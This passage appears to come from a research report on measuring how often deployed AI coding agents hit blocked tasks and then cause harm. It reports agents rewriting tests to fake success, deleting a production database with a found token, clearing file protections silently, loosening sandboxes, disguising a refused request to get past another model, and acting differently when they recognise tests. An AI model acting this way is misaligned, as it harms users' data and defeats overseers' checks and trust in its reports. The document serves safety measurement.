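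High scores can hide infeasible tasks. The rating instructions treat saved code changes as a strong sign of success and give a lot of weight to how the session ended. A session could therefore score high if the agent rewrote a failing test and reported that everything passed, and the user didn't notice. Looking for infeasible tasks only among failed sessions would miss cases where the agent cheated successfully, which are the cases a harm rate is supposed to capture.

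Labeling a task infeasible requires positive evidence of the obstacle, such as a refused permission and a sign that no permitted alternative existed. The rules of evidence that Chen, Zhao and colleagues wrote for their laboratory faults could serve as a model. AgentLogs has the necessary detail because it records the arguments and results of tool calls. It also links sessions to pull requests and their later history, which may show whether somebody else finished the work. The task was feasible if another agent with the same access finished it, and infeasible for the agent if a person finished it using a password the agent lacked. If nobody finished it, its feasibility remains unknown.

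Missing sessions add to the problem. If abandoned sessions made up 30% of all sessions and each scored zero, Baumann and colleagues' average success score would fall from 73.2 to 51.2.

The same calculation works for blocked tasks. If a share a of all sessions is missing, the true frequency is

p = (1 − a) × p_seen + a × p_missing

where p_seen and p_missing are the frequencies among recorded and missing sessions. Suppose that 1% of recorded sessions involve an infeasible task, that 20% of sessions are missing, and that 10% of the missing ones involve an infeasible task, because people give up on them more often. The true frequency would then be 2.8%, nearly three times the recorded one. These inputs are invented, and no one has measured p_missing for SWE-chat.

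### Turns, tasks and sessions

A researcher has to choose a unit to count, and the log collections name their units differently. AgentLogs uses "session" for one execution of the agent, which most other studies call a turn. Its "task" is close to what other studies call a session, a series of exchanges that usually concern one set of code changes. The 635,886 "sessions" in AgentLogs therefore correspond to the 95.1 million turns in the Copilot study, and its 363,624 "tasks" to the 13.5 million Copilot sessions. TraceLab calls a turn a "request".

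The average number of turns per session also varies widely, from 1.7 in AgentLogs to 6.1 in the Copilot study, 9.2 in TraceLab and about 13 in SWE-chat. If 1% of turns in each collection involved an infeasible task, up to 1.7% of sessions would be affected in AgentLogs and up to about 13% in SWE-chat. These maximums assume that no session is affected twice. Someone who compared the session figures could conclude that SWE-chat users set far more infeasible tasks, when the only difference is the length of their sessions.

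Session length also varies within each collection, which averages don't show. At least half the TraceLab sessions contain a single request, while the longest 1% contain 137 or more. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being infeasible, 1% of single-request sessions would contain at least one infeasible request, compared with 75% of sessions with 137 requests. The session-level frequency would then depend mainly on how many very long sessions the collection includes.

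Counting turns also has a drawback, because one blocked task can take up many turns. Suppose that in a ten-turn session, the user asks for something infeasible, tells the agent four times to try again, and then moves on to other work. That single task accounts for half the turns. An agent that explains the problem at once will have fewer blocked turns than one that keeps trying, even if their users ask for the same things. A frequency meant to describe users' requests should not depend on the agent's behaviour.

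Tasks are the best match for laboratory runs, but logs don't mark where one task ends and the next begins. A reader or a language model has to find the boundaries, and people will disagree about some of them, such as whether "now add tests for it" starts a new task. If the labels include each task's session and turn numbers, a researcher can use them to calculate frequencies per task, per session and per turn, then choose the one that fits the available harm rates.

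It also helps to record how much the agent did in each session. Copilot sessions long enough that the software had to summarise their earlier contents made up 7.8% of sessions but 38.9% of tool calls. If infeasible tasks are concentrated in these long sessions, perhaps because agents keep trying, they could occur in few sessions but still account for much of what agents do.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

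The sample should come from all sessions in the period, including short, failed and abandoned ones, and someone should check the list of sessions before drawing from it. In AgentLogs, for example, code-review requests made up 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions between November 24 and December 8, 2025. Such requests are rare at other times, and Richards and colleagues think GitHub only briefly recorded them as agent sessions. They make up about 5.5% of the whole collection, and leaving them in would lower the apparent frequency of every other kind of task.

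Breakdowns tend to cluster within projects. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a 51.9% chance of containing a breakdown if the previous session in the same repository did, and a 33.6% chance otherwise. Malformed commands persisted most strongly. When two consecutive sessions both had breakdowns, malformed commands were about four times as likely in the second if they had occurred in the first. A damaged test suite would presumably also block one session after another until somebody repaired it.

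A researcher therefore learns less from a hundred sessions in one project than from a hundred in different projects. AgentLogs covers 40,565 repositories with an average of about nine tasks each, so a researcher could take one task from each of 10,000 repositories. This would give a small hobby project the same weight as a busy one unless the researcher weighted each task by the number of tasks in its repository. With equal weights, if 0.5% of the sampled tasks were infeasible, the margin of error from sampling alone would be about ±0.14 percentage points, and unequal weights would widen it.

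Reading 10,000 logs by hand would take too long, so a language model has to do most of the labelling. Results from Tang and colleagues suggest that one pass is not enough. Their model first reported 29,896 breakdowns, and a second pass that checked each one against the quoted evidence rejected 46% of them. In some of the rejected cases, the first pass had flagged behaviour that the developer never complained about. In others, it had counted an action as not done because the log didn't show it. When Tang and colleagues removed the detailed list of such errors from the second pass's instructions, it accepted many more breakdowns, and 27 of 30 that they checked by hand were false.

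Tang and colleagues cut the middle out of long agent turns to fit sessions into the model's input. On 30 sessions processed both ways, the breakdowns found with and without the cuts overlapped by 81.8%. The cuts could affect the detection of blocked tasks more than that of breakdowns in general, because the line that shows the block is often an error message deep inside a tool's output.

Running a second model is a useful check, but similar totals are weak evidence that the two models agree, because they can count about the same number of infeasible tasks while disagreeing on which tasks those are. On 500 sessions, GPT-5.4 found 340 breakdowns and Claude Opus 4.8 found 362. When both models labelled the causes of the same breakdowns, they agreed only 60% of the time.

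### Correcting for the classifier's errors

Even a good classifier will get some sessions wrong, and for rare task types the errors can outnumber the real cases. The correction needs two properties of the classifier. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of infeasible sessions that it flags as infeasible. Specificity (Sp) is the share of all other sessions that it correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true frequency, the classifier flags a share Se of the infeasible sessions and a share 1 − Sp of the rest, so the total flagged share q is

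q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The formula requires Se + Sp to be greater than 1, meaning that the classifier does better than chance.

Suppose a classifier flags 3% of sessions as infeasible, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% on the remaining sessions, which are ordinary, underspecified or broken. The estimated share of infeasible sessions is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. In 10,000 sessions, about 128 would be infeasible, and the classifier would flag 103 of them. It would also flag 2% of the other 9,872, or 197, so about two out of three flags would be wrong.

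If the specificity is 97% instead, the estimate drops to zero, because false alarms alone would explain all the flags. The table shows how strongly the estimate depends on specificity. The last column uses the invented harm rates from the worked example and assumes that any change in the infeasible share is offset by an equal and opposite change in the share of ordinary sessions.

| Specificity | Estimated infeasible share | Deployment risk R |
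|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| 99% | 2.5% | 0.89% |
| 98% | 1.3% | 0.51% |
| 97% | 0% | 0.13% |
| 96% | Below zero | None |

A negative estimate means that the specificity is higher than assumed or that the sample happened to contain unusually few flags. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less here. With the specificity at 98%, lowering the sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 1.3% to 1.7%.

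The specificity therefore has to be known to within a fraction of a percentage point, which takes many hand-labelled sessions. Baumann and colleagues tested each of their classifiers on 100 examples. That is reasonable for describing common behaviour, but 98 correct out of 100 is compatible with a true specificity from about 93% to 99.4%. With 5,000 sessions hand-labelled as not infeasible, the margin shrinks to about 0.4 points either way, and the estimate would range from about 0.8% to 1.8%, before counting the uncertainty in q and in the sensitivity.

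Reading the flagged sessions themselves takes less work. In the example, someone who read all 300 would find the 103 real cases, so at least 1.03% of the sample is infeasible, whatever the classifier's specificity. To estimate how many cases the classifier missed, they could also read a random 1,000 of the 9,700 unflagged sessions. If those contained three cases, the total would be between roughly 1.1% and 1.9% of the sample. This range is slightly narrower than the previous one and requires reading 1,300 sessions instead of 5,000. Since infeasible tasks contribute so much to R, this is probably the best use of a small team's time.

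Published accuracy figures usually can't replace these checks. Tang and colleagues report that their model's cause labels matched the expert labels 72% of the time, but the formula requires the sensitivity and specificity for each cause. If the sensitivity for underspecified instructions were 72% and the specificity 95%, the corrected share of breakdowns would be 15.5%, close to the published 15.36%. With a specificity of 90%, it would be 8.6%, so the error can be large even for a common category.

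A classifier's sensitivity and specificity may also change with the data. One tested on open-source projects could raise more false alarms at a bank, where refused permissions are routine and a colleague can often grant access within minutes. Anyone who applies a classifier to a new group of users should check a new sample by hand.

The hand labels are a weak point too. In Tang and colleagues' study, two researchers gave the same causes in only 65% of cases before they discussed their disagreements. It may be just as hard to judge from a log whether a task was infeasible or merely beyond the agent's ability. If experts can't agree on a session, the correction will reproduce whichever view was used for the final label. One solution is to publish two frequencies, one that counts the disputed sessions as infeasible and one that doesn't.

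## What incident reports can and cannot show about frequency

Serious harm is rare in usage logs, but incident collections contain hundreds of cases because they include only those in which something went wrong. For the same reason, they can't show how often deployed agents are blocked or cause harm, but they can help show how much more likely harm becomes once an agent is blocked.

### How four collections gather and check incidents

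METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intention. Of these, 18 come from METR's own capability tests, 2 from companies that shared them anonymously, and 24 from public documents, mostly the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. An AI agent searched the public documents, and METR kept every individual incident described in enough detail. In its own tests, METR had found more than 100 solutions that cheated, but listed only the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review. A Claude model then graded how far each agent had overstepped and how hard it had tried to hide this.

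METR adds incidents to its count as it finds them, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave the total as 44 after the July 2026 attack. The developers know of many more incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September Axios report that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for reports of AI scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and of related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They collected 3,391,950 posts from between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting a problem or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model kept the 183,420 posts that might show an incident. Claude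 Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts reached the threshold of 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents, about three quarters of which had the minimum score of 5. On 52 posts that two experts had also scored, Claude agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other. This comparison tests how well Claude reads a post, so a convincing fake could still be counted as an incident.

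*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 unverified user reports from GitHub issues and the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong. The project also collects posts from X and entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, but leaves both out of its published figures for licensing reasons. A language model sorts the reports into fourteen kinds of misbehaviour, and the published set includes only those it labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9.

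*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) covers far fewer cases in much more detail. A script ranked 1,161 GitHub issues about Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI by signs that an agent had done something consequential against its user's expectations. Yan made decisions on 106 issues and reconstructed 30 episodes from the full threads, in some cases checking the explanation against the product's source code. One person did all the coding, and 510 issues that the script had marked as promising remained unread. Yan deliberately chose well-documented cases and warns that the counts describe only these episodes.

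### Why a count of incidents gives no rate

The number of incidents in a collection, N, is a product of three quantities:

N = S × h × r

Let N be the number of incidents in the collection, S the number of sessions, h the share of sessions with a harmful action, and r the share of harmful sessions that reach the collection. The collection supplies only N. If N is 700, then h is 0.07% with 10 million sessions and one harmful session in ten reaching the collection, but 0.007% with a billion sessions and one in a hundred reaching it. A company that knows S can calculate N/S, but this is only a lower limit on h, and only if the incidents are genuine and distinct.

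Some published totals look like denominators but cannot show how often agents fail. Dividing the 698 incidents by the 183,420 flagged posts gives 0.38%, but this is a share of alarming posts on X. A broader search that let in more jokes and complaints would lower it without any change in how agents behave. *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* (2026), a guide to setting up a coding agent, reports that 20.5% of the reports at Reward Hacking in the Wild involve significant or severe harm, but that the failure rate per session remains unknown.

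A rough calculation suggests that r is very small. Tang and colleagues found eleven cases of hard-to-reverse damage, or about one in every 1,900 sessions. At the same rate, the 13.5 million Copilot sessions that Liu and colleagues studied, all from one week, would have produced about 7,200 cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild contains 121 reports of severe harm in total. The 7,200 is only a rough guide to scale, because the users differ and damage that is hard to reverse may still be minor.

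### How severity, publicity and duplicates affect the count

People report some harms more readily than others. Severe harm makes up 3.4% of the reports at Reward Hacking in the Wild, while hard-to-reverse damage made up 0.07% of the episodes in which developers in Tang and colleagues' study objected to something. The two categories don't match exactly, but an almost fiftyfold difference suggests that a lost database is much more likely to prompt a public post than an unwanted edit. People do report minor cases too, since 40.7% of the reports at Reward Hacking in the Wild involved no real damage.

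Harm that nobody notices never gets reported. In 16 of Yan's 30 episodes, the user noticed the problem only after damage had occurred. Users usually discover a deleted folder eventually, but they may never notice a weakened test. This may explain why only 1.2% of the reports at Reward Hacking in the Wild involve test tampering, while 17.2% involve destructive actions, even though laboratory agents often tamper with tests. Developers inside companies may also be unable to share transcripts, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out. They think the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data.

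Publicity can bring in more reports even when agents haven't become any worse. For example, after an agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS in April 2026, the founder's widely read account ended with an appeal to other customers who had experienced something similar.

Well-known incidents also produce many accounts of the same event. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed 197 of their 895 posts (22%) as duplicates. They grouped posts with similar wording, merged groups that named the same product and action within 60 days, and checked 14 viral incidents by hand. This method may count separate incidents as one, for example when two people lose files to the same product in the same month. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that when a widely used system harms many people in the same way, the reports may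 not contain enough detail for an editor to tell the cases apart. It is therefore hard to know whether a count ends up too high because of duplicates or too low because of merged cases.

### The fivefold rise on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts flagged as possible incidents grew by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. Incidents therefore grew by a factor of about 2.9 relative to flagged posts, so more talk about the subject doesn't explain the whole rise.

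This factor includes any growth in the number of sessions, so it doesn't measure the growth in the harm rate alone. In the formula above, the growth in N is the growth in S, h and r multiplied together. If discussion is a fair measure of the growth in reporting, and the number of agent sessions tripled, the harm rate would have changed by a factor of 4.9 / (1.7 × 3), or 0.96, a slight fall. If the number of sessions had not grown, the harm rate would have risen by a factor of 2.9. Discussion probably also grows with the number of users, in which case dividing by both figures corrects twice for some of the same growth.

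Developers released several new models and agent products during those five months, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues name wider use, more capable models and changed reporting habits as possible causes of the rise. Users may also have learned to post better evidence. A post needed a clear transcript or screenshot to reach the threshold, and the share of flagged posts that reached it went from 0.2% to 0.6%. The rise is far larger than chance would produce, but a significance test can't separate these causes.

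### How much likelier harm is after a block

Many of these problems cancel out if researchers ask only what share of the incidents involved a block. Let B mean that a session contains a blocked task, and H that it contains a harmful action. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | B) = P(B | H) × P(H) / P(B)

P(H | not B) = P(not B | H) × P(H) / P(not B)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(H), the overall harm rate that incident collections can't supply:

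P(H | B) / P(H | not B) = odds(B | H) / odds(B)

Incident reports can give the odds of a block among harmful sessions, meaning the probability that such a session included a block divided by the probability that it didn't. The odds among all sessions have to come from usage logs, and no log study has measured them yet.

Suppose that 60% of incidents and 3% of all sessions involve a block. The odds of a block are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 among incidents and 0.03/0.97 = 0.031 among all sessions, so harm is about 48 times as likely in a blocked session as in one without a block. The table shows the same ratio for other invented shares.

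| Share of incidents with a block | If 1% of sessions are blocked | If 3% are | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.8 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 66.0 | 21.6 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 148.5 | 48.5 | 13.5 |

Under-reporting doesn't change the 60% if people report harm after a block and other harm at the same rate, even if that rate is only one session in a thousand. If they report harm after a block at k times the rate of other harm, the odds among reported incidents are k times too high, and the ratio has to be divided by k. With k = 4, the ratio falls from 48.5 to about 12. Blocks would make no difference only if k were 48.5, which seems unlikely.

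k could be above or below 1. An agent that gets around a refused permission makes a better story than one that misreads a request, which would raise k. But an agent that fakes its way past a block may appear to have succeeded, so nobody reports it, which would lower k. If people were only half as likely to report harm after a block as other harm, the true ratio would be 97.

Incomplete reports add more uncertainty. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 45 clearly followed a block, 30 clearly didn't, and 25 were unclear. Leaving out the unclear cases puts the share that followed a block at 60% again. Counting them all as unblocked gives 45%, and counting them all as blocked gives 70%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 26 to 75.

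If the log study counts a session as blocked when any task in it was blocked, the incident study must do the same, even when the harm came from a different task. The ratio also doesn't prove that blocks cause the harm. Long sessions give an agent more chances both to get stuck and to make an unrelated mistake, so it would be better to compare sessions of similar length.

The share of incidents that involved a block can also be used to check the weighted sum. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented figures, blocked tasks of all three types make up 15% of sessions and 85% of harmful sessions, so harm is about 31 times as likely in a blocked session as in an unblocked one. If only 30% of a representative sample of incidents involved a block, some of those frequencies or harm rates would be wrong.

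### Coding the PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The founder describes the event in detail (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the hosting company, Railway, published its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The table's codes for this incident come from both accounts.

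| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | A "routine task" in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing | Crane; exact request unknown |
| Did a block come first? | Yes, the agent ran into a credential mismatch | Crane |
| Which task type? | Probably broken, since somebody could presumably have corrected the credentials | Inference |
| What did the agent do? | It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, without asking | Crane; Abdelwahab confirms the token and the deletion |
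| What was the harm? | The agent exceeded its authority, and customers temporarily lost three months of records | Crane |
| Was it permanent? | No, Railway later recovered the data | Abdelwahab |

The task type is the least certain entry. Crane published neither the request nor the full log, so it is unclear whether the mismatch made the task impossible to finish without help. If the agent had a permitted way around the mismatch, the task counts as ordinary under the definitions used for weighting. It is also unknown whether the agent tried anything else first, or how often PocketOS's agents had met similar mismatches and stopped.

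The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it should have asked or found a non-destructive solution. A language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action.

An incident's recorded severity depends on when someone codes it. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was working from a three-month-old backup and did not know whether Railway could recover the rest. Abdelwahab later reported a full recovery. Railway has since changed its system so that customers can undo such deletions for 48 hours. The same command would now do much less damage, so a harm rate based on outcomes would fall even though the agent had not changed.

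Whether an incident appears to involve a block can also depend on the database. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* blames the agent for "misinterpreting a routine task" and leaves out the credential mismatch, so anyone coding from it would find no block. The news report in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) mentions the mismatch, although it dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday.

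One episode in Yan's study is harder to classify. A Claude Code agent tried to move some folders, but the move failed because the destination wasn't empty. The agent then ran a command that deleted five project directories. It could perhaps have picked an empty destination instead, which would make the failed move an obstacle in an ordinary task. Counting every failed command as a block would raise the share of incidents classified as blocked. It would probably raise the share of blocked sessions even more, because commands often fail in normal work, so the ratio of the first share to the second would shrink.

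### What a collection would need to record

None of the four collections publishes a consistent record of whether the agent met a block before the harm. METR grades overreach and deception, Shaffer Shane and colleagues score the evidence of scheming and the harm, and Reward Hacking in the Wild labels the kind of misbehaviour and the damage. Yan's codebook comes closest, since it covers what the user expected, what the agent did, when the user noticed and where the control failed, but it has no general entry for an obstacle before the harm.

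The descriptions often contain the answer anyway. In one incident from X, a coding agent asked another model to transcribe a video, and the other model refused. The agent then presented the job as an aid for people with hearing impairments and got its transcript. In another, a user asked an agent to clear a cache and it wiped an entire drive, with no sign that anything had blocked it. A researcher could therefore code many existing incidents by hand. A record that supports the odds calculation would need at least these fields:

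- the user's request, and the tools and permissions the agent had
- whether a block came before the harmful action (yes, no or unknown), with the message or event that shows it
- what caused the block, and whether somebody could have removed it
- whether the agent had a permitted alternative or a way to ask for help
- the harmful action, with its outcome and any later recovery in a separate field
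- whether each fact comes from a log, a person's account or the agent's own explanation
- the product, the model, the date and the length of the session, so that the incident can be compared with similar sessions in usage logs
- an identifier shared by all reports of the same event

Someone also has to fill in the fields for each incident. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification scheme for the AI Incident Database that separates known causes of a failure from likely ones, which would suit incidents where a block is likely but not confirmed. When they wrote, only 188 of more than 750 incidents had been classified with it. If volunteers classify only the incidents that interest them, the share of classified incidents that involve a block will again be biased.

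Coding a random sample would avoid this and take much less work. If 60% of 200 randomly chosen incidents involved a block, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. If 3% of sessions were blocked, the ratio would then be between roughly 37 and 65, before any correction for k.

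## When laboratory rates and past frequencies fail to carry over

Even with an exact count of blocked sessions, the weighted sum is right only if agents behave in real use as they did in the laboratory and the mix of tasks hasn't changed since it was counted. No study found so far has measured the same agent's harm rate on the same kind of block in both settings. But there is evidence on several of the differences between the settings, and some have very large effects. In one experiment, adding a single rule to a project's instructions cut a model's harm rate from 94% to zero.

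### How a real block differs from a laboratory one

Some blocks are easier to notice than others. On the impossible bug fixes that Zhong and colleagues built, GPT-5 cheated more often when one test value was wrong than when the tests openly contradicted each other. Some of the extra cases may be honest mistakes by an agent that trusted the test. Under the strict instructions, GPT-5 rarely cheated on either version of the puzzles.

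In real work, contradictory requirements seldom appear side by side. One may be in a ticket and the other in a document that another team wrote years ago. If agents cheat more when a conflict is harder to see, rates from tests with obvious conflicts are too low for these cases.

What the instructions forbid has a much larger effect. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real sessions from SWE-chat and cut each off partway. From there, one language model played both the user and the computer for up to three exchanges, while the model under test played the agent. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file but got an error because the file was read-only. Three recent models got around the protection in 87–94% of the audits, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so most often.

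Lim and Neo then repeated the scenario with a rule in the project's instruction file against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped breaking the protection, but Kimi K3 still broke it in 13 of 100 audits. In one of those, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it.

Without the rule, an agent could mistake the read-only error for a fault and think it was making a repair, but that doesn't explain every case. In one audit, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified a flag that someone had set to protect the file, cleared it, and continued for sixty more messages without telling the user. Whether this counts as harm depends on the scoring rule. A laboratory that counts only violations of explicit instructions would not record it, though the file's owner might well object.

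*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of agents whose memory still contains withdrawn instructions, found a similar gap. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials where no rule opposed it and in 12.9% of trials where an explicit prohibition did. The two groups used different scenarios, so the gap can't be attributed to the prohibition alone. Most of the violations came from one scenario about deleting backups, where the rule allowed an exception with written approval. Agents broke that rule in 46.1% of trials and the other four rules in 4.6%. The backup scenario also differed in another way, so the exception may not explain the higher rate. If exceptions do weaken rules, laboratory tests with flat prohibitions will underestimate how often agents break rules in offices where most rules have exceptions.

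A written rule may also never reach the agent. In some of the public incidents Yan examined, the software never loaded the rules in a subdirectory, or listed forbidden actions without checking them. An agent may break even a rule it has read. Matter told agents not to replace missing packages, which reduced fabrication but did not eliminate it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted.

A harm rate for real use therefore has to average over sessions with and without a working rule. If c is the share of sessions in which the rule exists and reaches the agent, then

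h = c × h_rule + (1 − c) × h_no rule

Suppose 80% of projects forbid changes to protected files, and the software loads the rule correctly in 90% of those. Then c is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rate in this scenario would be 0.28 × 94%, or about 26%. The two shares are invented, but a company could measure its own.

### Who can answer, and what the agent can reach

In many laboratory runs, a blocked agent has no user to ask, though asking is the most obvious honest response. The escalation option that Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested prevented most unsafe requests, so an available user should usually lower the harm rate. This applies more to an agent in an editor with a developer watching than to a cloud agent that works overnight.

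A user who is present can also add pressure. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit repeatedly and told them which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on the conflicting bug fixes was 38%, compared with 33% for a single submission. A developer who keeps replying that the tests still fail may have a similar effect.

Simulating the user only partly solves this problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real ones on retail tasks. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers also asked more questions than real people and were more polite. An agent that gets a patient, well-phrased answer to every question will probably do less harm than one whose user replies "just make it work", but the experiment did not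 measure harm.

The shortcuts open to an agent depend on what it can reach. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the system rejected the agent's credential while a colleague's valid one sat in a nearby file. The three models used the colleague's credential in only 1–6% of audits. That figure includes runs in which the agent never found the credential, so it is too low for agents that have found one.

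Shared computers offer more chances of this kind. For *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) logged activity on Harvard's research computing cluster between July 7 and August 1, 2026. Coding agents there run under their users' accounts, with access to shared project folders. When agents met a permission error, a failed security check or a missing package, they sometimes made files writable by everyone, switched off certificate checks, retried as an administrator, or loosened their own sandbox. In three weeks, the researchers also found 127 exposed API keys, which are passwords for software services.

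These observations show that agents weaken safeguards after real errors as well as staged ones. They can't be used to check a laboratory rate, because Zheng and colleagues don't report how many permission errors the agents met or how many they handled properly. A careless change on the cluster can also affect other people's files, unlike one in a laboratory container. But the cluster may offer more honest ways to deal with a blocked task, such as contacting a support desk, so an agent's ability to affect more people doesn't always mean a higher harm rate.

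### Whether the agent can tell that it is in a test

Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how recognisable tests are in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026). They collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from several kinds of traditional test, including impossible coding tasks, and from real ChatGPT conversations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts in every test category as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations.

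The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in production mainly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Some of the gap may also come from comparing coding with chatting, because the production sample excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A real coding session might look more like a test than the average ChatGPT conversation does.

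A high detection rate does not mean that the model behaved differently. The detector had the whole transcript and an explicit question to answer, while an agent fixing a bug has no particular reason to ask whether the bug is real. The agent may also notice that it is in a test and carry on as before.

Williams and colleagues therefore used two other measures based on the model's written reasoning. Statements that the model was being evaluated appeared in 1.20% and 26.80% of GPT-5.2's samples in their two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in production. Reasoning about how its work would be overseen, which they call metagaming, appeared in 61.87% and 76.03% of test samples and 0.12% of production samples.

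They also had a model judge whether these thoughts had influenced what GPT-5.2 did. The judge found an influence more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments, where GPT-5.2 continues real past conversations. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the thoughts affected decisions, but it is one model's judgment of another's reasoning. It doesn't show what GPT-5.2 would have done without the thoughts, or whether they raised or lowered the harm rate.

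The share of runs in which the agent recognises the test limits how far this awareness could distort the measured harm rate. Let a be that share and h_lab the measured rate. If no aware run is harmful, the harm rate among the other runs is h_lab / (1 − a). If every aware run is harmful, it is (h_lab − a) / (1 − a). The table gives both limits for a measured rate of 30% at three of the shares above.

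| Share of runs in which awareness could matter | Lowest rate in unaware runs | Highest rate in unaware runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 29.1% | 30.4% |
| 26.8% | 4.4% | 41.0% |
| 76.0% | 0% | 100% |

If agents recognise the test in 1.2% of runs, awareness is a minor problem, but at 76% the laboratory rate could be wrong by any amount. These are worst cases, though they assume that unaware runs resemble real sessions. An agent may also recognise a test without writing that down, so the true share of aware runs, a, may be higher than a count based on written reasoning.

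### Which way awareness pushes the rate

Models may behave better when they think someone is checking. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that adding a note that the model was being evaluated made models more likely to say so and greatly reduced the bias. If the same holds for blocked tasks, laboratory harm rates are lower than the rates in real use.

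Other results suggest the opposite. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, rewrote 371 role-play prompts to look less like tests and gave both versions to six models. With the rewritten prompts, deceptive answers fell by 25 percentage points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 points. Taken at face value, these results mean that the test format made the models look worse than they would in real use.

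However, rewriting a prompt can also change the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague, while in the rewrite a user asks for advice on how to do it. A model might play a dishonest character but refuse to help a dishonest user, whether or not it suspects a test. Xiong and colleagues also chose each rewrite by its score on a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), such probes can respond to a prompt's format rather than to the model's awareness of being tested.

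*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that a model may misbehave in tests because it infers that the researchers want it to, so tests might exaggerate misconduct. In its experiments, models trained to be more sycophantic seemed better at noticing signs of a test. An impossible task with an obvious trap could prompt this kind of misbehavior, though none of these three studies used blocked coding tasks.

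We don't know whether awareness of being tested raises or lowers the harm rates that matter here, so scaling every laboratory rate up "to be safe" would be a guess. A better approach is to run the same blocked task with and without the signs of a test. Researchers can also alter a model's activations so that it behaves less as if it were in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues in which this shifted outputs towards those seen in deployment. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

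Basing audits on real sessions removes many of the signs of a test. Lim and Neo had a judge compare pairs of transcripts and pick the more realistic one. Their audits won 42% of comparisons with real sessions, while the original sessions they were based on won 43% and audits that a model invented from scratch won 29%. The transcripts contained a hint that the agent suspected a test in 5 of the 900 audits and 1 of 100 unmodified sessions. At least once, Kimi K3 raised the possibility that the lock on the file was a "test/sandbox mechanism".

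### A paired test of the transfer assumption

Even realistic transcripts don't prove that an agent would have done the same in a real session. Showing that requires comparing matched cases. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that control smart homes, by replaying the same scenarios in simulation and on real devices and using independent sensors to check what had happened. It used some of the trials to learn which properties of a scenario made a simulated pass unreliable. The resulting profile predicted real failures better than a baseline that ignored those properties in all eleven held-out sessions.

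A coding version could begin with real sessions in which the agent met a confirmed block. Researchers would rebuild each one in the laboratory, run the same model with the same tools, and compare the harm rates. The ratio between them is a transfer factor tₖ for that task type, and the weighted sum becomes

R = Σ wₖtₖhₖ

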